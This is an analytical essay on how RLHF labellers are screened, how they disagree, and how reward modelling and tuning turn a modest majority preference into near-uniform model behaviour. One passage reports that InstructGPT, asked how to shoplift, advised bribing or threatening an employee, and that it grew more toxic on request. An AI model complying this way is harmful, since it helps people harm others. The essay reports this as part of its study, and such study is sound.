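Suppose a developer asks applicants to mark 40 completions as toxic or not toxic, and compares their answers with those of its researchers. To pass, an applicant must match the researchers on at least 30 completions, or 75 per cent. Half of the applicants come from a group whose members agree with the researchers on 85 per cent of such items, and half from a group whose members agree on 65 per cent. Neither group would seem extreme to an interviewer.

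If each item is an independent chance to match, the number of matches follows the binomial distribution, the same mathematics that gives the number of heads in 40 tosses of a weighted coin. An applicant who matches with probability p passes with probability

P(pass) = the sum, for k from 30 to 40, of C(40, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(40 − k)

Here k is the number of matching answers, and C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 40 items match. The probability of passing is 97 per cent for p = 0.85 and 12 per cent for p = 0.65. If 100 people apply from each group, about 97 from the first and 12 from the second pass, so the first group outnumbers the second in the pool by about eight to one.

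This effect is hard to see from average scores. A typical member of the second group gets 26 items right, only four short of the pass mark, but a cut-off turns a modest difference between the groups' averages into a large difference in how many from each group get the job.

| Test | Passes among those who agree on 85% | Passes among those who agree on 65% | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 items, pass mark 60% | Almost 100% | About 80% | About 5 to 4 |
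| 40 items, pass mark 75% | 97% | 12% | About 8 to 1 |
| 100 items, pass mark 75% | Over 99% | About 2% | Over 40 to 1 |

Test designers usually prefer longer tests because luck affects the scores less. When a test selects labellers by their agreement with reference answers, lengthening it also makes the pool more uniform, because fewer people who disagree with those answers pass by luck. A developer who lengthens the test without considering where the reference answers came from may therefore end up with fewer dissenting labellers.

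The example is simpler than real recruitment. OpenAI used several measures and did not apply its cut-offs mechanically, and real applicants do not fall into two distinct groups. The example's numbers are not estimates of what happened to InstructGPT's applicants.

### Does screening measure skill or values?

Developers could reply that such tests measure care and competence, and that personal values have little effect on the results. Someone who misses an open threat in a completion has misread it, whatever their politics. Ouyang and colleagues write that applicants were given detailed instructions for the labelling test. Röttger and colleagues' labellers agreed far more often when they had detailed guidelines, which suggests that people with different opinions can apply the same rule. An applicant who can set aside her own view and follow the rule passes because of her skill.

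This reply is less convincing for sensitive speech. OpenAI defined such speech by the feelings it could provoke, which depend on the reader, and the reference answers came from researchers at one company. If the test measured only skill, the same applicants should pass when another competent team, say in Dhaka, writes the reference answers. That seems likely for slurs and threats, but much less likely for text that is "judgemental" or "political".

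OpenAI's instructions for rating toxicity allow for disagreement about what is toxic. They define toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and give labellers a scale from 0 to 2. The middle grade covers text that is slightly toxic or that "could be considered toxic by some people". A labeller can use that grade without deciding which people are right, but a test that measures labellers' agreement with the researchers has to treat one answer as correct.

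An applicant's overall rate of agreement with the researchers cannot separate skill from values. The two groups in the example above might be equally careful and differ only on contested items. Suppose 20 of the 40 items are clear-cut and every applicant matches the researchers on 95 per cent of those. On the 20 contested items, the first group matches on 75 per cent and the second on 35 per cent. The overall averages are still 85 and 65 per cent, and about 98 per cent of the first group pass, compared with 7 per cent of the second.

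An applicant who shares the first group's views but carelessly guesses on a little over half of the items would also match about 65 per cent of the time. The developer therefore can't tell from the score alone whether an applicant was careless or disagreed with the researchers.

The pattern of mistakes would distinguish an applicant who guesses from a careful one with different views. Someone who guesses makes mistakes on both clear-cut and contested items. A careful person with different views makes few mistakes on the clear-cut items, and on the contested ones tends to give the same "wrong" answers as others who share those views. A developer could therefore admit applicants based on the clear-cut items alone and use the contested ones to learn how applicants differ. Ouyang and colleagues do not publish a breakdown of mistakes by type of item, so readers cannot tell how many applicants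 failed for each reason.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested, but did not try, a change to the labelling task that would also help with screening. A developer could ask people to describe a problem with a summary or suggest a correction, instead of asking which summary is best. Two labellers who disagree about whether a missing fact is worse than a clumsy sentence might still agree that both are faults. Such a test could therefore check that applicants read closely without requiring them to have the same priorities.

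Limited evidence suggests that OpenAI's screening may have made little difference on everyday prompts. The company hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers without giving them the test, and used them only for evaluation. If the test had strongly selected for skill or shared values, the screened labellers should have agreed with one another more often than the unscreened ones, but they agreed slightly less often, at 73 per cent against 77 per cent.

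A large effect on difficult subjects might not show up in this comparison. Only about 7 per cent of the prompts in the comparison training data had sensitive content, and about 1 per cent asked for a moral judgement, so the average mostly reflects requests for stories and lists of ideas.

Whether developers can fairly require labellers to agree with them also depends on the labellers' role. In Coyne's terms, a labeller who extends the developers' judgement must share it or at least be able to reproduce it, so agreement is a reasonable test of competence. Testing for agreement is a mistake when labellers represent the public, because it excludes people for views the developers ought to hear. OpenAI's screening was well suited to choosing labellers who would extend the developers' judgement, but the researchers also hoped that these labellers would be sensitive to the preferences of many groups.

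### How a careful pool trained an obliging model

Labellers chosen for their ability to recognise harmful text may still prefer it. InstructGPT's training instructions put helpfulness first, so even a labeller with a perfect score on the screening test could be right to prefer an insult when the prompt asked for one.

The researchers measured the models' toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for a model to complete. They sampled 5,000 openings so that mild and highly toxic ones were about equally common. Every model completed them under three conditions: with no instruction, with a request to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with a request to be as biased and offensive as possible. Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated the toxicity of each completion.

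The table gives average toxicity scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The middle column is for a model trained to imitate labellers' written answers but not yet trained on comparisons.

| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | After imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

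Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were prompted to be respectful. The average toxicity score in their table is only 16 per cent lower, but the number of toxic outputs and the average score need not change by the same amount. Without the instruction to be respectful, the advantage disappeared. When both models were prompted to use offensive language, InstructGPT's average score was 40 per cent higher than GPT-3's.

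Human judgements gave similar results for the two milder conditions. Labellers rated completions of 1,729 openings and found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with instructions to be respectful, and about as toxic without instructions.

These results suggest that the model learned to do what the user asked more than it learned to avoid toxicity. The middle column supports this reading, because the large rise in toxicity on request appears only after training on comparisons, even though the same team of labellers made the comparisons and wrote the answers for the imitation stage. A labeller who puts helpfulness first rewards the model for following requests, including requests for offensive text.

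Other explanations are possible. In the human ratings, the imitation-only model was the least toxic but also wrote the least natural continuations, and the researchers suspect that its text may have been very short or broken. They also did not repeat the experiment with the same labellers and instructions that put harmlessness first, which would have isolated the effect of the instructions.

An example that the researchers selected to illustrate the problem shows the same tendency. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave practical advice, including bribing or threatening an employee. The researchers attribute this to training data that prioritised helpfulness.

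Ouyang and colleagues left teaching models to refuse requests to later work, partly because someone must decide which requests a model should refuse, and the answer varies with the use. For example, toxic text can be useful to someone training a filter to detect it. They also feared that a model might learn to refuse innocent requests.

### Selection at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's researchers made little use of reference answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that they expected crowdworkers who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the AI to be better judges of its answers. They therefore assessed people mainly on the sophistication and variety of their conversations, which they found easy to judge by reading, rather than on agreement about which answers were helpful or harmless.

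The researchers limited the crowdworkers' freedom to interpret the two criteria by telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should also reward honesty. In the part of the project about harm, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then chose the more harmful of two answers. They would not have failed a test for having an unusual idea of harm.

According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what AI developers publish about this work, Anthropic mainly hired people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It chose workers with "Master" status, which reflects a good record on the site, and kept those who completed the most work. It later hired others through Upwork, a site for freelancers.

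The link between good writing and good judgement was a conjecture. Selecting for good writing also affects who labels, because people who write fluent English and have time for a lot of online work are not a random sample of the population. According to Chalkidis, 68 per cent of Anthropic's labellers were white, about 80 per cent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 per cent had a university degree. All of them were in the United States.

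Where a company recruits can limit the range of views in its labeller pool before any test begins. Anthropic's labellers were all in one country even though it did not test for agreement, while OpenAI did test for it and still had at least ten nationalities among 19 respondents. A developer who wants a broader pool would have to change the recruitment as well as the pass mark.

Anthropic also differed from OpenAI in how it handled conflicts between criteria. It collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate projects, and its researchers adjusted the weight of each during training. Labellers therefore did not have to decide how much harm to accept for the sake of a useful answer, which reduced the influence of their own priorities and left that decision to the company.

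Meta reports in *Llama 2* (2023) that it asked annotators to write answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. If a prompt could lead to a problematic answer, they had to put harmlessness ahead of being informative and helpful. Meta also sorted problematic answers into categories and gave annotators examples. This order of priorities is the reverse of the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT's training data, although Meta's instruction applied to people who wrote answers for the model to imitate.

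According to Chalkidis, Meta screened applicants in several stages. They took tests of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They answered questions on sensitive topics, graded existing answers and wrote their own. Meta checked how well they understood its guidelines and how closely their judgements matched its standards for quality and for sensitive topics.

Here the guidelines serve as the reference answers. Applicants who think the rules are too strict can still pass by applying them correctly, which is an advantage over selecting for agreement with researchers' opinions. But Meta was selecting people whose answers matched company policy, so their labels are poor evidence of what the labellers themselves would prefer.

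Chalkidis points out that all of Meta's published tests concern the people who wrote answers. It is unclear whether the people who supplied about 1.4 million comparisons also took these tests. Meta didn't publish how many annotators it used or their demographics.

### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Chalkidis examined public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He asked the same ten questions about each family, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its annotators, and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete information). Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published detailed information about their early models, and their later documents contained much less.

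The following table gives his findings on labellers for models released in 2025.

| Model | What the developer published about labellers | What it published about aims or data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google, March) | Nothing | Areas that its safety policies cover, such as hate speech |
| Llama 4 (Meta, April) | Only that suppliers provide human data | Mixes human data with AI-generated data |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic, May) | Outside companies engage and manage the workers, whose tasks include choosing preferred outputs | Continues to use a written list of principles |
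| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, May) | Nothing | Aims for helpfulness, engagement and style |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August) | Nothing | Trained to follow company safety policies and to flatter users less |

Developers still name their criteria, but they no longer explain how those criteria affect recruitment. Alibaba, for example, published six standards for labelling Qwen 2.5's data, including truthfulness, conciseness and "debiasing", but did not say who applied them or how it chose those people. Without reference answers, readers can't tell whether "debiasing" meant removing stereotypes, avoiding political opinions or following a particular policy.

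In its report on the first Gemini model, Google said it considered gender presentation, age, and racial and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". Chalkidis could not establish whether these included preference data. The statement is also about who takes part, and does not describe any tests that participants had to pass.

He suggests several reasons for the decline. Developers now write more about reasoning and new abilities, they may think their methods have changed too little to need describing again, and they increasingly use feedback from AI models instead of human labels. He does not rule out commercial secrecy. He also criticises the silence for hiding how much these systems depend on human work, and cites journalists' reports since 2023 that companies outsource much of this work to poorer countries.

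The documents do not show which explanation is right. A company that publishes nothing about screening may have a strict test, a loose one, or hardly any human labellers left to screen. Chalkidis's review, last updated in September 2025, covers only what companies chose to publish.

Research datasets give more information about their labellers. Lv and colleagues reported in 2026 that they chose experts with at least a master's degree, a criterion that narrows the pool by education without requiring applicants to agree with anyone. Lambert's book suggests that disclosure about open models was still incomplete in 2026. InstructGPT's 2022 appendix describes screening more fully than any of the 2025 documents that Chalkidis reviewed, though it omits how many people applied and how many failed.

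## Do different people label the same completions differently?

People often label the same completions differently, even when they have the same instructions and passed the same test. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which is how often two people judging the same items give the same answer.

### How often labellers agree

Ziegler and colleagues checked agreement on two of their tasks after collecting the data. They sampled 100 questions that five labellers had each answered, and two of the researchers answered them too. Each question offered four completions, so people choosing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time.

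| Who is compared | Most positive continuation of a story | Best summary of a Reddit post |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

The margin of error is 2 percentage points for pairs of labellers and 5 points for the other pairs.

When judging positivity, labellers agreed with a researcher slightly more often than with one another. Random mistakes could explain this if the researcher made fewer of them than the labellers did. When judging summaries, labellers agreed with one another more often than with a researcher. Random mistakes don't easily explain that, so the labellers probably shared some way of judging summaries that the researchers did not use. They may have been checking for copied sentences, as the researchers suspected some of them did.

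Ouyang and colleagues report higher agreement rates for InstructGPT, at 72.6 per cent among the screened labellers and 77.3 per cent among the unscreened ones. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier project on summaries in which researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time.

The agreement rates don't show that InstructGPT's labellers were almost twice as consistent as Ziegler and colleagues', because the first rate is for choices between two completions and the second is for picking the best of four. Two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two completions and a quarter of the time when there are four. Picking the best of four is also a stricter test. If one labeller ranks four completions A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 per cent, but disagree about which completion is best.

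A rough correction for chance is

corrected agreement = (observed rate − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate)

As with kappa, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On positivity, Ziegler and colleagues' labellers score 0.17 and the two researchers score 0.49. InstructGPT's screened labellers score 0.45 if chance agreement is 50 per cent, which is doubtful because they could also report ties. The correction also does not account for how similar the completions were. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had a harder choice because the four completions they compared came from the same model.

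The unscreened group's higher rate may have causes other than better labels. These labellers worked only on evaluations, which compared completions from models of very different quality. If the screened group's rate came partly from pairs that were closer in quality, the unscreened group had an easier job. Labellers can also agree because they use the same shortcut, such as always picking the longer completion, which would not measure helpfulness. Or the unscreened labellers may have been more alike. OpenAI had chosen the screened group partly for its range of knowledge about sensitive speech, and people who notice different problems in a text will sometimes rank it differently.

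### Carelessness, unclear instructions and values

Suppose a parent asks a model how to get a teenager to do homework. Completion A recommends taking away the teenager's phone, and completion B recommends agreeing on a timetable together. Most labellers choose B, but three choose A. One clicked the wrong button. Another wasn't sure whether "helpful" meant what works tonight or over a year, and settled on tonight. The third believes parents should be strict. These three choices look identical in the dataset, although a developer would want to discard the first, rewrite the instructions because of the second, and think hard about the third.

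An agreement rate cannot separate these causes. The following invented situations all produce a rate of about 73 per cent when labellers must choose between two completions.

| Situation | Why two labellers agree about 73% of the time |
|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the same completion, but each person picks the other one by mistake 16% of the time | Both are usually right, and occasionally both make the same mistake |
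| The instructions settle 45% of pairs, and labellers guess on the rest | They always agree on the settled pairs and agree on half of the others by luck |
| Two equally large groups hold different values and disagree on 55% of pairs | Labellers from the same group always agree, and those from different groups agree on 45% of pairs |

More careful labellers would resolve the disagreement in the first situation, and better instructions would resolve it in the second. In the third, labellers disagree even though they have all understood the task and done it well.

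*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement and divides its causes into the text, the task and the labeller. It also distinguishes random variation, such as lapses of attention, from systematic variation, such as stable personal biases. A model can learn to predict systematic variation. The causes can combine, as when groups of labellers read an ambiguous sentence differently because their experiences differ.

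Random variation in labellers' answers is large. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found that labellers gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. If two people with identical views were each this inconsistent, independently of each other, they would agree only about 75 per cent of the time, which is close to InstructGPT's agreement rate of 73 per cent. The tasks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but an agreement rate in the seventies need not mean that labellers hold different values.

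A developer can test for each cause of disagreement in a different way. To measure inconsistency, they can ask the same person about the same pair again some days later, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. To measure how much disagreement comes from the wording of the instructions, they can give matched groups different instructions, as Röttger and colleagues did. Their detailed guidelines raised agreement without changing anyone's values, because people who followed them set their own views aside.

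To detect differences in values, a developer needs several labels for each item and a record of who gave them. If nearly all the labellers who prefer the strict answer to the parent are over 60, or belong to the same church, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. With three anonymous labels per item, the developer can see a two-to-one split but can't tell whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority.

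A clear difference between groups can have causes other than different values. For example, labellers who learned English as adults may miss a joke that native speakers find insulting. Age, sex and nationality are only rough guides to what a person believes. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 finding that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

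### Who finds a text toxic?

Most of the evidence on how labels vary with labellers' identities comes from research on toxic and hateful language. People in these studies rate single texts rather than compare completions, but they answer a question similar to the one developers ask labellers when they want a model to give harmless answers.

Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that conservative labellers were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A friendly remark in this dialect can look rude to an outsider. In a 2021 study by Larimore and colleagues, white and non-white labellers differed significantly in how they rated racist language. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) cites both results. Xu and Jurgens describe research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. In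 such cases, the labellers in the minority may be the ones who understand the text.

Researchers often report agreement on such tasks as Krippendorff's alpha, which they calculate as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the amount researchers would find if they shuffled all the labels among the items. Alpha uses the same scale as the corrected rate above, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. It works when items have different numbers of labels, and on rating scales it can give large differences more weight than small ones.

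Suppose labellers mark texts as toxic or not toxic, and use each label half the time. Two randomly chosen labels then differ 50 per cent of the time. If labels for the same text differ 38 per cent of the time, the raw agreement rate is 62 per cent and alpha is 1 − 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.24. If only a tenth of the labels were "toxic", the same alpha would correspond to a raw rate of about 86 per cent, because people would agree on "not toxic" most of the time by chance. A high raw rate can therefore hide a lack of agreement about the rare cases that matter most.

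*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared five datasets that record labellers' traits. The datasets include a large toxicity dataset (Kumar and colleagues, 2021) and the DICES safety dataset (Aroyo and colleagues, 2023). In DICES, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations.

For each dataset, the researchers used a regression to predict people's ratings from their traits. The last column gives the trait with the largest coefficient, meaning that belonging to one of its groups shifted the predicted rating most.

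| What people judged | Items | Labellers | Average labels per item | Alpha | Strongest trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (DICES) | 350 | 123 | 123 | 0.24 | Race (0.56) |
| Toxicity | 107,620 | 17,172 | 4.7 | 0.27 | Age (2.06) |
| Offensiveness | 1,500 | 262 | 8.7 | 0.29 | Age (1.35) |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 2,230 | 589 | 3.3 | 0.29 | Age (2.53) |
| Politeness | 3,718 | 506 | 6.7 | 0.44 | Race (1.43) |

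Agreement was low on both safety and toxicity, but labellers' traits predicted the ratings much better for toxicity. Xu and colleagues describe the demographic signal in the safety data as weak and suggest that harmfulness is complicated to judge. The coefficients are only roughly comparable, since they depend on the rating scale and the largest one may come from a small group. Still, the 123 people who rated safety disagreed a great deal, and their race, age and sex explained little of the disagreement, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that demographic groups disagree.

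The researchers then tested whether a model could predict each person's rating. Their own model, which has specialised components for different demographic groups, made smaller errors than its competitors for every group in the toxicity data. On the safety data, a general language model did best. This fits the regression results. But the specialised model also learned about individual labellers, so its success on toxicity does not come from demographics alone.

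### Why traits can matter and still predict poorly

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tried to predict individual labels in the same toxicity data. They grouped people by one trait at a time, such as age. Using the real groups predicted labels no better than using randomly shuffled ones, and the researchers concluded that demographic traits could not explain how people labelled.

Zhang and Çöltekin reached a different conclusion by combining traits, including education, politics, race, religion and income. They measured success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the texts that a person called toxic and flags fewer others. A model that saw only the text and learned a separate pattern for each labeller scored 0.54, while their best model with the combined traits scored 0.65. On a hate-speech dataset, the scores were 0.61 and 0.73. They think earlier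 attempts failed because most people had labelled too few texts for a model to learn each person's habits separately.

Another explanation is that the combined traits helped the model identify individuals. The training and test data contain different texts but many of the same people. Judging by the researchers' counts, about two thirds of the people in the toxicity test data and almost everyone in the hate-speech test data also appear in the training data. If a dataset contains only one bisexual, conservative woman over 65 with a doctorate, those traits are enough to identify her. The model could then learn how she labels without learning anything about the groups she belongs to. Testing it only on people who aren't in the training data would show how much of the improvement remains.

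A real difference between groups can also be of little use for predicting one person's answer. Suppose members of one group call 55 per cent of contested posts toxic, and members of another call 45 per cent toxic. A researcher with thousands of labels could easily detect the difference. But someone who knew only a labeller's group, and guessed "toxic" for the first group and "not toxic" for the second, would be right only 55 per cent of the time.

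Labellers' traits also matter more for some tasks than others. Xu and Jurgens report that traits do not consistently explain disagreement about less socially charged matters, such as whether two words have similar meanings. A developer who recruits a wider range of people to judge summaries of car manuals may therefore see no change in the labels, but labels for answers about policing could still change.

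### PRISM

The toxicity studies ask people to judge text chosen by somebody else. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues let people choose the subject of their conversations with language models, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries in late 2023, and 1,396 of them then talked to the models. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

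The researchers recruited English speakers through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States to census figures for age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller studies to include people from other countries. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Participants first described how they thought an AI model should behave. They largely agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, qualities that scored an average of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely.

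They then held about six conversations each. In some they could discuss anything, and in others the researchers asked them to raise something that mattered to them or that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score out of 100 without showing the number. The best-rated model continued the conversation. Kirk and colleagues gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own opinions.

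The researchers ranked the models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. They treated every pair of ratings as a contest between two models and counted a gap of up to five points as a tie. The scoring works as if someone moved repeatedly from one model to another, tending to move towards the one that had won more of the contests between the two. A model scores higher the more time this person spends there, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one.

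The ranking depended on who took part.

| Model | Rank among all participants | Rank within one group |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 2nd | 6th in the United States |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 7th | 14th in Asia |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 14th | 7th in Africa |

A developer who asked only the African participants would therefore have ranked Mistral 7B well above where the whole group put it.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of 100 people from all the participants, the scores of the top ten models varied so much that no model was a clear favourite. The two census-matched samples included at least 600 of the 1,500 participants, leaving at most about 900 for all the other regions. The three changes in the table are also among the largest the researchers found, and picking the largest changes tends to exaggerate how much groups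 differ.

People in different groups also talked about different things. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more often than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. The subject also affected how the models ranked. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and less well in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Regional differences in the models' ranks may therefore partly reflect what people asked about.

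In a few cases, different people asked nearly the same question, which let the researchers check whether preferences differed only because people chose different subjects. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People still preferred different answers, so the choice of subject does not explain all of the differences.

Participants also gave higher scores to longer answers and to those that ended with a question, and lower scores to refusals and to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Together, the features the researchers tested explained only 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

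Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They drew between 10 and 100 people from a census-matched sample, found the model the group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited the rest. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 American men tended to make worse choices for the population than mixed groups of 100.

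The models chosen by groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better on average across the population than those chosen by mixed groups, but worse for people who were not white. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white groups' choices. When Americans saw four models side by side, even the most popular one was their favourite only 45 per cent of the time.

These are ratings of finished models, whose answers the researchers limited to about 50 words. They show that different people would choose different models, but PRISM's experiments did not test whether models trained on each group's preferences would differ.

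### A study in which groups gave similar answers

The clearest evidence against large differences between groups comes from *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an AI model to help write 2,262 short requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action, and asked ten people about each request which action was preferable. In one request, somebody has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting. Across all the requests, 550 people gave about 23,000 answers.

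In every scenario, one action expressed a trait, such as empathy or impulsiveness, and the other went against it. The table shows how often people in each group favoured the action that expressed the trait.

| Trait | United States | England | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 and over | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Controlling emotions | 46% | 50% | 48% | 51% | 47% | 48% |
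| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 41% | 43% | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% |

No gap is larger than five percentage points, and the researchers describe the rates as consistent across groups. A developer who hired only women or only men to label everyday dilemmas about friends, colleagues and money would probably have obtained much the same averages.

However, two groups can have the same average and still disagree about individual cases. Suppose young people advise empathy towards a lazy colleague but not towards a strict parent, and older people advise the reverse. Each group then favours empathy in half the cases. A typical scenario in this study has five or six American answers and about four English ones, too few to show reliably whether the two countries disagree about it. The published breakdown also leaves out politics, religion and race, and about 93 per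 cent of the answers came from Americans and English people. The study therefore gives good reason not to expect large average differences by age or sex, but it does not contradict the findings on politics and toxicity or on world regions in PRISM.

Individuals still disagreed, but the models Taubenfeld and colleagues tested did not reflect this disagreement. The researchers asked 25 models for advice on the same scenarios, told them to recommend one action, and sampled 20 answers from each. Where people were split about evenly, a model gave its more common recommendation over 91 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers instead took one answer from each of ten models by different developers, agreement was only modestly lower, with at least 83 per cent on average recommending the same action. Telling the models to recommend one action may account for some of this uniformity, but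 it does not explain why models from different companies so often chose the same one.

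## What does training do when labellers disagree?

When labellers disagree, training combines their choices into a single set of scores. The scores reflect how often the pool chose each kind of completion, but not who chose it or how much they cared. Tuning can then make the model almost always produce the kind of completion that only a modest majority of labellers chose.

### From choices to scores

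According to Lambert, almost every developer reduces labellers' answers to "chosen" and "rejected" and fits them with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every completion a score, or reward, r. The probability that a labeller chooses completion A over completion B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

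P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which Wang and colleagues also used for HelpSteer2-Preference. Adding ten points to every reward has no effect, because only the differences between rewards matter.

The loss used to train the reward model comes from asking which rewards would make the recorded choices most probable. If the labeller chose A, the model gave that choice a probability of σ(r_A − r_B). If the labeller chose B, it gave σ(r_B − r_A). Both cases can be written as σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity for training to reduce:

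loss = −Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A choice to which the model gave a probability of 88 per cent adds 0.13 to the loss, while one to which it gave 12 per cent adds 2.1. Training therefore changes the rewards most where the model gave labellers' choices a low probability.

The formula has a term for each completion's reward but none for the labeller. Using it means assuming that one reward function describes everyone, and that labellers who disagree are giving noisy readings of the same scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. This could be the labeller's identity, the criterion they applied or even the day of the week.

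### Two groups, one reward

Suppose somebody asks a model how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Completion A gives sound advice and swears about the landlord. Completion B gives the same advice politely. Labellers in group 1 find the swearing friendly and choose A 90 per cent of the time, while those in group 2 dislike it and choose A 20 per cent of the time. The dataset contains many such pairs, from which the reward model learns how much higher A's reward should be than B's.

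Let w be the share of labels that come from group 1. The share of all labels that favour A is

p = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w)

If d is A's lead, r_A − r_B, the average loss per label is

L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p. In other words, training adjusts the lead until the predicted share of choices for A matches the observed share. Solving for d gives

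d = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

If group 1 supplies 60 per cent of the labels, A wins 62 per cent of the time and its lead is about 0.49. If group 1 supplies 30 per cent, A wins 41 per cent of the time and its lead is about −0.36, so the reward model scores the polite answer higher, even though no labeller's preferences have changed. The lead changes sign when group 1 supplies three sevenths of the labels, or about 43 per cent.

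Screening can easily move a pool across that line. The invented 40-item test left about eight people from one group for every one from the other. If the larger group were group 1 and the smaller were group 2, A's share of the wins would rise from 55 to 82 per cent.

A reward model trained on group 1 alone would put A ahead by 2.20, and one trained on group 2 alone would put A behind by 1.39. The pooled lead of 0.49 corresponds to a person who chooses A 62 per cent of the time, but neither group contains such a person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user. A pool of identical people who each chose A 62 per cent of the time would produce the same lead, so we can't tell from the reward whether the labellers disagreed with one another or were each undecided.

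### How a small majority becomes a large one

A developer who collects three labels per pair and keeps the majority's choice makes the larger side look larger still. If the three labellers come at random from the pool with 60 per cent from group 1, A wins the vote when all three choose it or exactly two do:

P(A wins the vote) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.24 + 0.44 = 0.68

The dataset now favours A in 68 per cent of pairs instead of 62, and A's lead rises from 0.49 to 0.74. A vote among five labellers would raise the share to 72 per cent. Like the filter in HelpSteer2-Preference, voting removes both mistakes and considered minority views.

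Tuning has a much larger effect. The penalty for moving away from the original model is β times a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. The policy with the highest average reward, after subtracting this penalty, has a known form:

tuned probability of a completion ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the expression for A by the one for B gives the odds between them:

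tuned odds of A = original odds of A × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, training raises the labellers' odds to the tenth power. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, odds of 62 to 38 become about 134 to 1, and the tuned model writes A about 99 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for pools with different shares of group 1. The last column assumes one label per pair, without a vote.

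| Labels from group 1 | Labels for A | A's reward lead | A wins a vote of three | Tuned model writes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 | 37% | 3% |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | 47% | 31% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 57% | 88% |
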